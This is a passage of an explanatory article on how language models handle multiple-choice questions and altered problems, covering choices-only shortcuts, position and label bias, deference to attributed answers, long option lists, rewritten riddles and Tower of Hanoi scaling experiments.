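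Shallow cues roughly halved the odds of a right answer on ARC. The paper also lists inconsistent reasoning, where the text doesn't support the chosen option, as a predictor of failure, but that result is just short of statistical significance in its table (p = 0.067). On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure. The ARC result suggests that shallow cues were not the main source of correct answers, perhaps because models used them when they had nothing better.

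All this assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model chose. The chains of thought passed three standard faithfulness checks, so the researchers treat them as soft evidence.

### The non-kitchen item

One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which releases heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The answer is right because an engine burns fuel, but the model's reason had nothing to do with heat.

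Balepur and colleagues fixed the question by replacing the car engine with a gas stove. A stove also burns fuel, so it is still the right answer, but it no longer stands out from the kitchen items. Gemini again looked for an outlier, grouped the other three options as related to heating or preserving, and wrongly chose the glass bottle. Guides for exam writers already recommend making the options similar in kind so that the right answer doesn't stand out.

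Like Pfungst's test with the horse, the repair changed the suspected cue while leaving the correct answer the same, and the model's choice followed the cue. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original success, though it comes from one question and one model. It also applies only when the model can't see the question. With the question in view, Gemini could have chosen the engine because engines burn fuel, and the odd-one-out rule would have given the same answer.

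*BenchMarker* turns this distinction into an automatic check. Balepur and colleagues ask three strong models to answer without seeing the question and to guess what it was. They flag an item only if the models choose correctly and the guessed question differs from the original. Picking the soda can would count as a shortcut if a model chose it as the only drink, but not if the model guessed the recycling question. GPT-5 judges whether the two questions match, and it agreed with human judges 82% of the time. The check has the same weakness as the 83% figure, because a model can guess the right question after choosing an option for a bad reason.

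### Options before or after the reasoning

Options can also help a model that has the question. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured this effect in 27 models on 15 benchmarks. In one condition, the model saw the question and options together and then reasoned. In another, it answered without seeing any options. In a third, it reasoned about the question first and only then chose from the options.

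The models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw no options. Part of any such gap is luck, because a model can guess among four options but can hardly guess a free-text answer. The researchers corrected for this with a measure they call exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy without them, and k is the number of options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 60% right in free text and 90% right with four options. Guessing at random on the 40% it couldn't solve would add 10 points, bringing it to 70%. Its exploitation is the 20-point difference between that 70% and its actual 90%.

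Reasoning models generally had the highest exploitation, but a model that scores well without options has less to gain from seeing them. OpenAI's o3, for example, already got 77% right without options. Grading may widen the gap between scores with and without options, since a program marked the free-text answers and may have rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form.

Two ordinary exam techniques, working backwards and elimination, can produce high exploitation. A model asked which of 2, 3, 4 and 5 satisfies x³ − 2x = 21 can work backwards by trying each number and finding that 3 is correct, because 27 − 6 = 21. It doesn't have to know how to solve a cubic equation. With elimination, a model that can show three of four options to be wrong can choose the fourth without being able to derive it.

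Both techniques raise scores above what a model could achieve on open-ended problems. Both are also comparative reasoning, because the model checks the options against the question. Trying each number in the equation is the simplest form of independent scoring. Exploitation is therefore a poor measure of shortcuts, though it is a good reason to distrust exam scores as predictors of open-ended work. When an assistant has to choose a tool from a list, the options are part of the real task, so skill at eliminating them is useful.

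Models can also exploit surface cues. When Raman and colleagues removed the questions, most models beat chance, Qwen3-32B by 13 points. Every reasoning model outscored every non-reasoning model on this test. Balepur and colleagues found only a small effect of reasoning, but they switched it on and off within the same model, whereas Raman and colleagues compared different models, whose training differs in many other ways.

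The researchers also estimated how much the options helped beyond what a model could get from them alone. They compared the non-reasoning models, and Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off for the final choice, under the two orders of presentation. After they subtracted choices-only success, all but one of these models still gained from seeing the options before reasoning. This gain fits elimination and working backwards better than cues in the options, because both techniques need the question.

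In another variation, an option meaning "none of the above" replaced one option in every question, and it replaced the right answer a quarter of the time. When models saw only the options, the lead of reasoning models over non-reasoning models shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. Some of this fall occurred because reasoning models guessed wrongly about how the test was written. They chose the new option 56% of the time, apparently because they suspected a trick. The smaller lead therefore doesn't show that the new option removed most of the cues.

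The ICML 2026 version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds a warning that a model's wrong choice often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made. A model that can't find its own result among the options may pick another for reasons unrelated to that mistake.

### Why it is hard to remove the cues

An obvious remedy is to make the wrong options harder to rule out. MMLU-Pro does this with ten options per question instead of MMLU's four. Most models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU when given only the options, but Raman and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the number of options, reasoning models still did better on MMLU-Pro without the questions than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

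Another remedy is to discard every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* on 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question eight times, seeing only the options in random order. Ovcharov dropped the questions it got right at least five times and a few with too few readable replies, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, below chance, but GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, scored 51.5%. Rewriting the wrong options instead lowered accuracy to 16.8%. That did not solve the problem either, because a score so far below chance means the options still carry information about the answer.

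The study also shows that a choices-only score can be a misleading measure of how much the options give away. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, but it answered A 92% of the time and A was the most common right answer, so its score above 25% may not reflect the options' content. Ovcharov corrected for such position preferences by placing the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model picks A, B, C and D with fixed probabilities whatever the options contain, its accuracy when the right answer is in a given position equals its probability of picking that position. The four probabilities add up to 1, so its average accuracy is exactly 25%, and anything above that must come from the content. Of eighteen models, only four kept a sizeable excess after the correction. GPT-5.6 had the largest, at 26.5 points, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 24.0.

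These models may be recognising the law itself. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to "perform minor everyday transactions", while a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the wording of the Ukrainian civil code. A model that knows the code can spot the genuine phrase without the question. This takes legal knowledge, but the model isn't judging the options on what the question asks, and it would choose wrongly if two options both stated the law correctly and only one answered the question. On LEXam, another legal benchmark, models scored at chance without the questions. Its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements in the question.

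### When the model has the question

A choices-only score shows how much information a particular model can get from the options, but not whether it relies on that information alone when it can also read the question. Suppose a model gets 55% right without the questions and 90% with them. The questions must have made the difference for at least 35% of the items. For the other 55%, the model may have used the question, cues in the options or both, and the scores don't show which. The smaller the gap between the scores, the less they rule out reliance on the options alone. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. Reasoning before answering widened the gap noticeably.

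A better test keeps the cues and changes what the question requires. "Which river is longer?" and "Which river is shorter?" can have the same two options, the Danube and the Rhine. Any rule based only on the options gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets exactly one right. A model that gets both right must have used the question.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, applied this idea to natural language inference. They took examples that a model could label correctly from one sentence and edited the other sentence so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both sentences could follow the change, despite the strong cue in the unedited sentence. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, covered more tasks and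 found that some models still relied on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

The most direct evidence on multiple-choice questions comes from *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024). Balepur and Rudinger built a set of 820 contrasting questions from six commonsense datasets on which models do well when they see only the options. None of the 12 models they tested showed reliance on choices-only shortcuts when given both the question and the options. They conclude that such shortcuts can't be the only reason models rank high on leaderboards, which doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. The result may not apply to GPT-5.6, because the tested models date from 2024 and GPT-5.6 can extract far more from a set of options than most models can.

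## Reordering, relabelling and adding options

Every option in a list has a position and usually a letter, in addition to its wording. Changing the position or letter should not affect which option a model chooses if it compares the options, unless one of them refers to the list itself, as "none of the above" does.

Swap consistency is the share of questions on which a model picks the same option (not the same letter) in every order tested. The remaining share is the flip rate. Accuracy can stay the same across orders even when the flip rate is high. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, each in both orders. It gets 50 right both times. On the other 50 it always picks the first option, which is right for 25 of them in one order and for the other 25 after the swap. The model scores 75% in both orders, but its flip rate is 50%.

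*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test of social bias that let a model answer "unknown". Reordering the options changed whether the model answered or abstained on 7.8% of the questions, but its overall rate of abstaining in a single fixed order was only 0.21 percentage points from the average over all positions.

Common statistical checks can miss such changes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares accuracy before and after a shuffle with McNemar's test, which checks whether changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right. In the invented example there are 25 of each, so the test would detect no difference. The paper also tests whether a model picks every letter equally often. That test would detect the bias in the example, where the model picks the first option 75% of the time.

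But a count of letters can't show how many answers depend on order. A model that ignored the options entirely, and picked first place on three-quarters of the questions and second place on the rest, would also pick the first option 75% of the time. It would flip on every question. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove a simple relation between the two quantities, which holds when every option appears equally often in every place:

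unevenness of all choices = flip rate × unevenness of the choices on questions that flip

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the shares that go to each place. The product is 0.25 both for the model that knows half the answers (0.5 × 0.5) and for the model that ignores the options (1 × 0.25), so researchers need the flip rate as well as the bias score. Ok and colleagues also show that accuracy limits the flip rate only loosely. With k options and accuracy A, the flip rate can be as high as k(1 − A), capped at 100%. At 75% accuracy, half the answers can flip with two options, and all of them can with four.

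### Place or letter

The first option is usually labelled A, so a model that favours it may be favouring its position (position bias) or its letter (label bias). Researchers can separate the two by changing the labels but not the order.

Ovcharov gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the Ukrainian judges' exam with the questions hidden and moved the right answer through all four positions. The model picked the last position 45% of the time and the first 7.7%. It got 65.0% right when the answer was last and 12.2% when it was first. He then replaced the options' Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. The share of first-position choices stayed between 9.0% and 9.8%, so the model was avoiding that position whatever its label. The share of last-position choices ranged from 31.0% with digits to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters, so the labels affected that preference. Earlier research had traced the bias mainly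 to the letters themselves.

Hiding the question probably exaggerates these preferences, because the model has less other information to base its choice on. Even with the question hidden, GPT-5.6 chose almost evenly among the four answer positions.

Even when a model sees the question, the position of the right answer can greatly affect its accuracy. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) moved the right answers to the positions that an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, picked least often, and its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. They also found that hiding the labels left accuracy at 67.1% and shuffling the options left it at 64.6%, but doing both reduced it to 23.8%. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had depended on shortcuts. But 23.8% is about what random answers would score, and two changes that each have little effect alone are unlikely to reduce accuracy to chance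 when combined. An error in matching the unlabelled, shuffled answers to the answer key would produce the same figure.

### Which place models favour

In April 2025 Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, reported that reasoning models tend to prefer the last option. They asked models to pick the better of two replies and compared accuracy with the better reply placed first and last. On the dataset with the largest effects, the results were:

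| Model | Trained to reason at length? | Better reply first | Better reply last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 90% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 39% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 60% | 85% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Yes | 61% | 72% |

Both reasoning models did better when the better reply came last. But DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, had the strongest preference for the last reply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the preference may therefore come from something in DeepSeek's training data rather than from reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's preference nearly disappeared on ten-option maths questions, where the model scored 97% with the options in their original order and 96% with the right answer last.

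Wang and colleagues suspected that models treat earlier text as preliminary thinking and later text as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two replies. DeepSeek models then chose the later reply more often. The researchers call this "superficial reflection bias", since the phrase gives no information about either reply. But in ordinary writing, "wait" after a statement often introduces a correction, so a model could take it as a hint that the first reply was wrong. Inserting a neutral sentence of the same length instead would help separate the effect of that hint from the effect of an interruption.

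Measurements from 2026 generally find smaller biases in the strongest models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude gave 29,580 answers to questions about military escalation, each with five options in random order. It picked the first option listed 22.1% of the time, compared with 20% for an unbiased model. With so many answers, the difference is far beyond chance, but the bias could have changed only a small share of them. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models choose among proposed answers to questions about videos. A small model, Phi-3.5, chose option A 4.25 percentage points more often than A was right and option F 7.51 points less often than F was right. GPT-5.6 Sol had no detectable preference for the first option, but it chose the last one too rarely.

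### When position only breaks a tie

An answer that changes with the order doesn't prove that the model failed to compare the options. It may have compared them, found them about equal and let position decide. A simple formula describes this possibility for two options:

log-odds of choosing the first option = b + d

Here b is a bonus for coming first, and d is how much better the first option seems on its merits. Swapping the options reverses the sign of d and leaves b unchanged. Suppose b is 1 and the Danube's advantage over the Rhine is 3. The model picks the Danube 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second. If the advantage is only 0.5, the figures are 82% and 38%, so the model's usual answer depends on the order, even though length affects both choices. If a model goes by position alone, d is always zero, and its usual answer depends on the order however much the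 rivers differ in length.

The useful test is therefore whether flips become rarer as the gap between the options grows. Ok and colleagues found that they do, across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. In about 85% of pairs made up of one question that flipped and one that didn't, the two leading options were closer in probability on the question that flipped.

A model can split its probability almost evenly between two options even when one is clearly correct. Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, and the model chose A, the first option, in all four rotations of the list. When "heat" was not first, it still received 32% to 44% of the probability, and the first option received the rest. The content of the options affected the model's answer, but less than their position did.

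In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two investments described by expected return and risk, answering in a single token without reasoning. When the investments were identical, most models chose almost entirely by position, which did no harm because neither choice was better. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model preferred it, as measured by log-odds averaged over both orders. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the bias matters only when the options are the same. Their method can't establish this, because averaging cancels b. The result shows that d favoured the better investment, but not that the better investment won in each order.

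A stronger test would measure the difference between the options independently of the model. An experimenter could pair rivers whose lengths differ by 10%, by a factor of two and by a factor of ten, and ask about each pair in both orders. If the model's choice stopped changing with the order as the difference in length grew, position alone could not explain its choices, though it might still be choosing the more famous river.

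### Crediting a wrong answer to an expert

Experimenters can also leave the options alone and add a sentence about what somebody else chose. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, did this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. They asked each model 11 versions of 1,000 questions in each of five languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu), which gave 220,000 answers.

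One version had no added sentence, and another had a neutral filler sentence. Four versions attributed a wrong option to an expert, a majority, another AI assistant or a student. Three attributed it to a source said to be right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The last two attributed the right option to an expert or a majority. For each question, all seven misleading versions used the same wrong option, so the differences between them can't come from how tempting that option was.

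The main measure counts only questions that the model got right without a cue, and asks how often it switched to the wrong option named in the cue. It switched 41.1% of the time when the cue cited an expert and 12.5% when it cited a majority. Results varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Expert | Majority | Source "right 20% of the time" | Source "right 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
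| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |

Unlike an option's position in a list, an expert's opinion is evidence, so following it isn't necessarily a shortcut. The models were not told that the expert's claims were invented, and when the expert backed the right option, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 84.9%. Gemma mostly ignored a source described as usually wrong and often followed one described as usually right, as a reader weighing evidence might. Qwen followed both about equally often, which looks more like copying the option named in the prompt.

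As with position, the cue had more influence on harder questions. Ravikiran and Vohra judged difficulty by how many of the other three models got a question right. In English, models switched on 6.6% of the easy questions and 27.8% of the hard ones, though the hard group was small. Many of the original correct answers to hard questions may have been lucky guesses. Ravikiran and Vohra also didn't report how often the neutral filler caused a switch to the same wrong option, so the rates of a few per cent could be noise, although the gap between expert and majority is too large to be.

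The models answered with a single letter without reasoning first, so these rates don't apply to models that reason before answering. Reasoning models can still be misled, though. When Wang and colleagues falsely told DeepSeek-R1 that most people favoured the wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on one set of paired replies and from 92% to 82% on maths.

### From 5 options to 160

Adding an option that is worse than all the others should not affect the choice among them. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. This changed the odds between the original two in all twelve models. Their index is 1 when the odds stay the same and falls towards 0 as they change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.503 (a threefold change in the odds) and Gemma 4 scored 0.122 (a fifteenfold change). The order of preference was more stable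 than the strength of preference, so the changes would mostly matter when a model only slightly preferred one of the original two.

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 options, each with one right answer. The tasks included finding the passage relevant to a question (HotpotQA) and choosing a diagnosis from hospital records (MIMIC). Accuracy fell in every task as the lists grew. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, going from 5 options to 160 lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B. On MIMIC, GPT-5.4 fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

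Some decline is inevitable, because each added option is another wrong answer the model might choose. To look for other causes, Lin and colleagues used the log-probability the model gave to each option's number to measure the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. The margin shrank as the lists grew. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA it became negative, meaning that on average the strongest wrong option scored higher than the right answer. The right answer's score fell steeply while the wrong options' scores stayed fairly steady, so the researchers conclude that the models became less confident in the right answer rather than more confident in the wrong ones.

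The margin between the right answer and the best wrong one can shrink as options are added even if a model scores each option soundly and independently, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives the right answer a weight of 8 and the best wrong one a weight of 1, out of a total of 10. Their probabilities are 80% and 10%. Now add many options, the best of which has a weight of 4, so that the total rises to 40. The right answer still has a weight of 8, but its probability falls to 20%. The best wrong option is now one of the new ones, with a probability of 10%, so the margin has fallen from 70 percentage points to 10.

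The effect of position is stronger evidence of a fault. With 160 options on MIMIC, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, and Qwen3-30B made 46%, although the right answers were spread evenly. Lin and colleagues also kept the wrong options fixed and inserted the right answer at different points. The later the right answer came, the less often Llama-3.1-8B chose it, and the more often the model kept the wrong option it had chosen before the insertion. A model that scored each option independently would give the right answer the same score in every position.

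Several controls address other explanations:

- Irrelevant text: adding up to 7,520 tokens of filler changed HotpotQA accuracy little, and even helped Phi-4-mini. On MIMIC it cost the three models 2.5 to 6.5 points on average.
- Longer options: wordier wrong options lengthened the 160-option MIMIC prompt from 13,120 tokens to 20,075, without consistently reproducing the drop that came from adding options.
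- Reversed numbering: giving early options the high numbers left the preference for early options in place, so a liking for low numbers can't explain it.
- Attention: Phi-4-mini's attention heads drew more on later options and Llama's drew on the list fairly evenly, yet both models chose early options.

The filler was only about half as long as a full list of 160 options, so the test with longer options is the better evidence that length alone isn't responsible. Length does seem to contribute on MIMIC.

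### Smaller groups and shuffled lists

Chain of thought often raised the models' accuracy, but accuracy still declined as the lists of options grew. The same was true when a model criticised its own first choice, saw worked examples or compared the options two at a time.

Two other remedies helped more. One splits the list into small groups, has the model pick a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners until one is left. The other shows the model the whole list in several random orders, then has it choose among its picks. Lin and colleagues report that each gained roughly 20 points at 160 options on both HotpotQA and MIMIC. In their detailed HotpotQA results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.5% with a single pass, 71.0% with small groups and 76.5% with shuffled orders. Small groups needed 42 model calls per question, while shuffled orders needed about six.

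The size of the gain from shuffling is uncertain. When the researchers repeated that method with five different sets of random orders, on the same model and dataset, the average was 54.4%, which is lower than the single pass. They don't explain the discrepancy. Small groups have a different weakness, because a right answer that loses an early round can't be chosen later.

Combining answers from several orders can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Ok and colleagues tested a method that multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and picks the option with the highest product. It removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

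## Rewording familiar problems and posing new ones

Besides shuffling the options, researchers can alter the question itself in two ways. They can change the wording and keep the answer, for example by asking which river "runs farther" instead of which "is longer". They can also keep almost all of the wording and change the answer, for example by replacing "longer" with "shorter".

Rewording a problem may cause a model that depends on a particular phrase to fail. But a model that reproduces a memorised solution to a famous problem can still pass, because the new wording may trigger the same solution, which is still right. Altering the problem so that its answer changes exposes such a model, since the memorised solution is now wrong.

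Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues changed school arithmetic problems in two ways in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned questions from a popular test, GSM8K, into templates so that a program could replace the names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, although the solution method was the same. They also added irrelevant remarks to questions, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Adding such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

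Those results came from 2024 models. By June 2025, Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, thought that models were becoming harder to trick in this way. The strongest models of late 2026 seem able to ignore irrelevant numbers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave values for both relevant and irrelevant quantities in 50 physics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them.

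### Riddles without the trick

The usual answer to the riddle "What has keys but can't open locks?" is a piano. Changing it to "What has keys and can open locks?" removes the trick, and a locksmith or a keychain will do. A model that still answers "a piano" has matched the familiar riddle without accounting for the change. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 pairs like this one by taking riddles from the internet and changing a few words of each to remove the trick, while keeping the structure and length.

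Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults at Princeton University each answered six questions on paper, three original and three altered. The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones.

The comparison between people and models on the original riddles is uneven because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle but couldn't do the same for models. They tested each model's memory by giving it the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. The table shows how many of the 30 originals some models completed almost exactly.

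| Model | Riddles recalled almost exactly | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Better recall of a riddle went with higher accuracy on the original and lower accuracy on the altered version, as one would expect if models were reciting answers. The mistakes also fit this explanation, because 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles used a trick where a plain answer would have been right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. It had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but usually detected that the question had changed, which shows that a model can remember a riddle without reciting its answer.

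All nine models used tricks less often on the altered riddles than on the originals, and the average share of answers that used one fell from 82.7% to 49.7%. The models were responding to the change, but not reliably. Fascendini and colleagues' conclusion that models don't evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it needs a trick is therefore too strong, even for the other eight models as a group.

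Some of the marking is also debatable. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the only accepted answer is that there are four people. But three people could also have one fish each and leave one over. Many altered riddles still end with "How is that possible?", which suggests a trick even when there isn't one. People saw the same phrase and mostly weren't misled by it, so it can't explain all of the models' errors. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode, so the results don't show how the same models would do if they reasoned before answering.

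### Longer versions of a known puzzle

A third approach keeps the rules of a puzzle but makes it bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A model that had only memorised the moves for small stacks would fail on larger ones, while a model that applied the general rule could still solve them.

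*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others at increasing sizes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and beyond some size each model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

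Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the design of the experiments. He argued that the larger Hanoi solutions reached the models' output limits and that some instances of the River Crossing puzzle had no solution. He also asked several models for a short program that would solve Hanoi with 15 disks, and they wrote correct ones, though he ran only a few trials. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors. Marcus dismissed it for that reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Some of its objections are right, however, so each still needs an answer.

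The objection about output limits mostly fails. At about ten tokens per move, the final list for eight disks takes some 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Even the list for 12 disks would fit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger stacks from their revised version, and the collapse remained.

A better explanation for part of the collapse is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing m moves without a mistake is pᵐ. At 99% per move, that chance is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. Accuracy would appear to collapse even though the model followed the same rule equally well at every size.

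Shojaee and colleagues found evidence against this as the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before the 50th move with 12. A constant error rate would put the first mistake in roughly the same place both times. When Lawrence Chan repeated the experiment, he found that from nine disks upwards, the model would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct procedure, and then write out a wrong list of moves without working through it. This could account for the difference, and would also explain why the model wrote less reasoning on bigger puzzles. It can't explain the failures at seven and eight disks, because the behavior only started at nine.

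Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time so that it wouldn't have to produce long answers. It still failed once there were around eight disks. A system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) later completed more than a million moves without a mistake by splitting the task into tiny steps and having models vote on each. So language models can carry out the procedure over a very large number of steps if something else catches their errors.

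The objection about River Crossing was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the original experiment had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The revised version stops at five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings.

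Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four, which took up to 200 correct moves, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The length of the solution alone therefore doesn't explain its failures. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and the model can repeat this until everyone is across. With three seats there is no such simple routine, and the model has to search for a solution.

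The short programs don't settle whether the models understood the Tower of Hanoi either, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could write the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in defence of banning code. But the ban means the puzzle tests whether a model can execute a long procedure by hand, which people also do badly. Lawrence Chan doubts that he could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and says he would write a script.

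The experiment is good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long manual procedures, but poor evidence that they lacked the rule. The finding may also be out of date. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the failures came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, though he added that revisiting the results would be interesting.

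### What small models can show

Nobody outside the company knows exactly which problems a commercial model was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small models from scratch on artificial puzzles. The models learned to transform strings of letters, for example by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and to write out the steps. They did well on puzzles like those in training, but often wrote fluent steps that led to wrong answers when given new combinations of transformations or strings of a different length. The researchers called such reasoning a "brittle mirage".

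Because they controlled all the training data, they knew that the test puzzles were new and in what respect. Their result shows that a model can learn to write plausible steps without learning a procedure that extends to new cases, but it doesn't show that large models do the same. Training on only a few letter transformations does little to favor a general rule, whereas a large model is trained on many kinds of problem and many ways of combining them. At least one small model, trained on computer programs and cited by Millière and Buckner, did learn a general procedure. One would have to find the same failures in GPT-6 Astra before applying the mirage result to it.

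### When people make the same mistakes

A model that fails when an irrelevant detail changes may still be reasoning, because people can fail in the same way. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models usually chose "warmer". When the soup was replaced by coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when it was replaced by stew.

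Directions caused similar trouble. If Chicago or a nearby painting is north of Ali, it is still north of him after he turns around. Both people and models did better with distant places than with nearby objects. Across all the scenes, people averaged 71%. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose pattern of errors best matched theirs, scored 61%. Its results for the different kinds of question had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) resembled people less because they avoided many of the common mistakes.

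When Studdiford and Lupyan showed a second group the same questions again, people tended to repeat their errors, and some wrote justifications for them, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the errors. But a few of them may be sensible guesses about what the writer meant. Writers don't usually mention a stove unless it matters, so a reader may assume that Ali is heating the soup. Models could have learned the same assumption from human writing.

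The human results are a problem for anyone who concludes from such errors that a model isn't reasoning. If a model can't be reasoning because its answer changes when a painting replaces a city, then people can't be reasoning either, and DeepSeek-R1 has a better claim to reason than they do. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up the inference or point to some other difference between people and models. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that everyday reasoning is largely pattern matching in both, but allow that people can step back and see their mistake.

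A human baseline can also count against models. People answered most of the altered riddles correctly, so the questions were not too confusing to answer, and the models' failures need an explanation that doesn't apply to people. Neither comparison shows how the models reached their answers, because different processes can produce the same mistakes.

Studdiford and Lupyan therefore examined the models' attention heads. For each scene they wrote variants that changed the relation and the answer, such as by replacing "north" with "south", and variants that changed only an irrelevant object, such as by replacing the painting with a mountain. They copied each head's activations from a variant into the original and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved. Some heads responded more to relations, and others responded more to objects.

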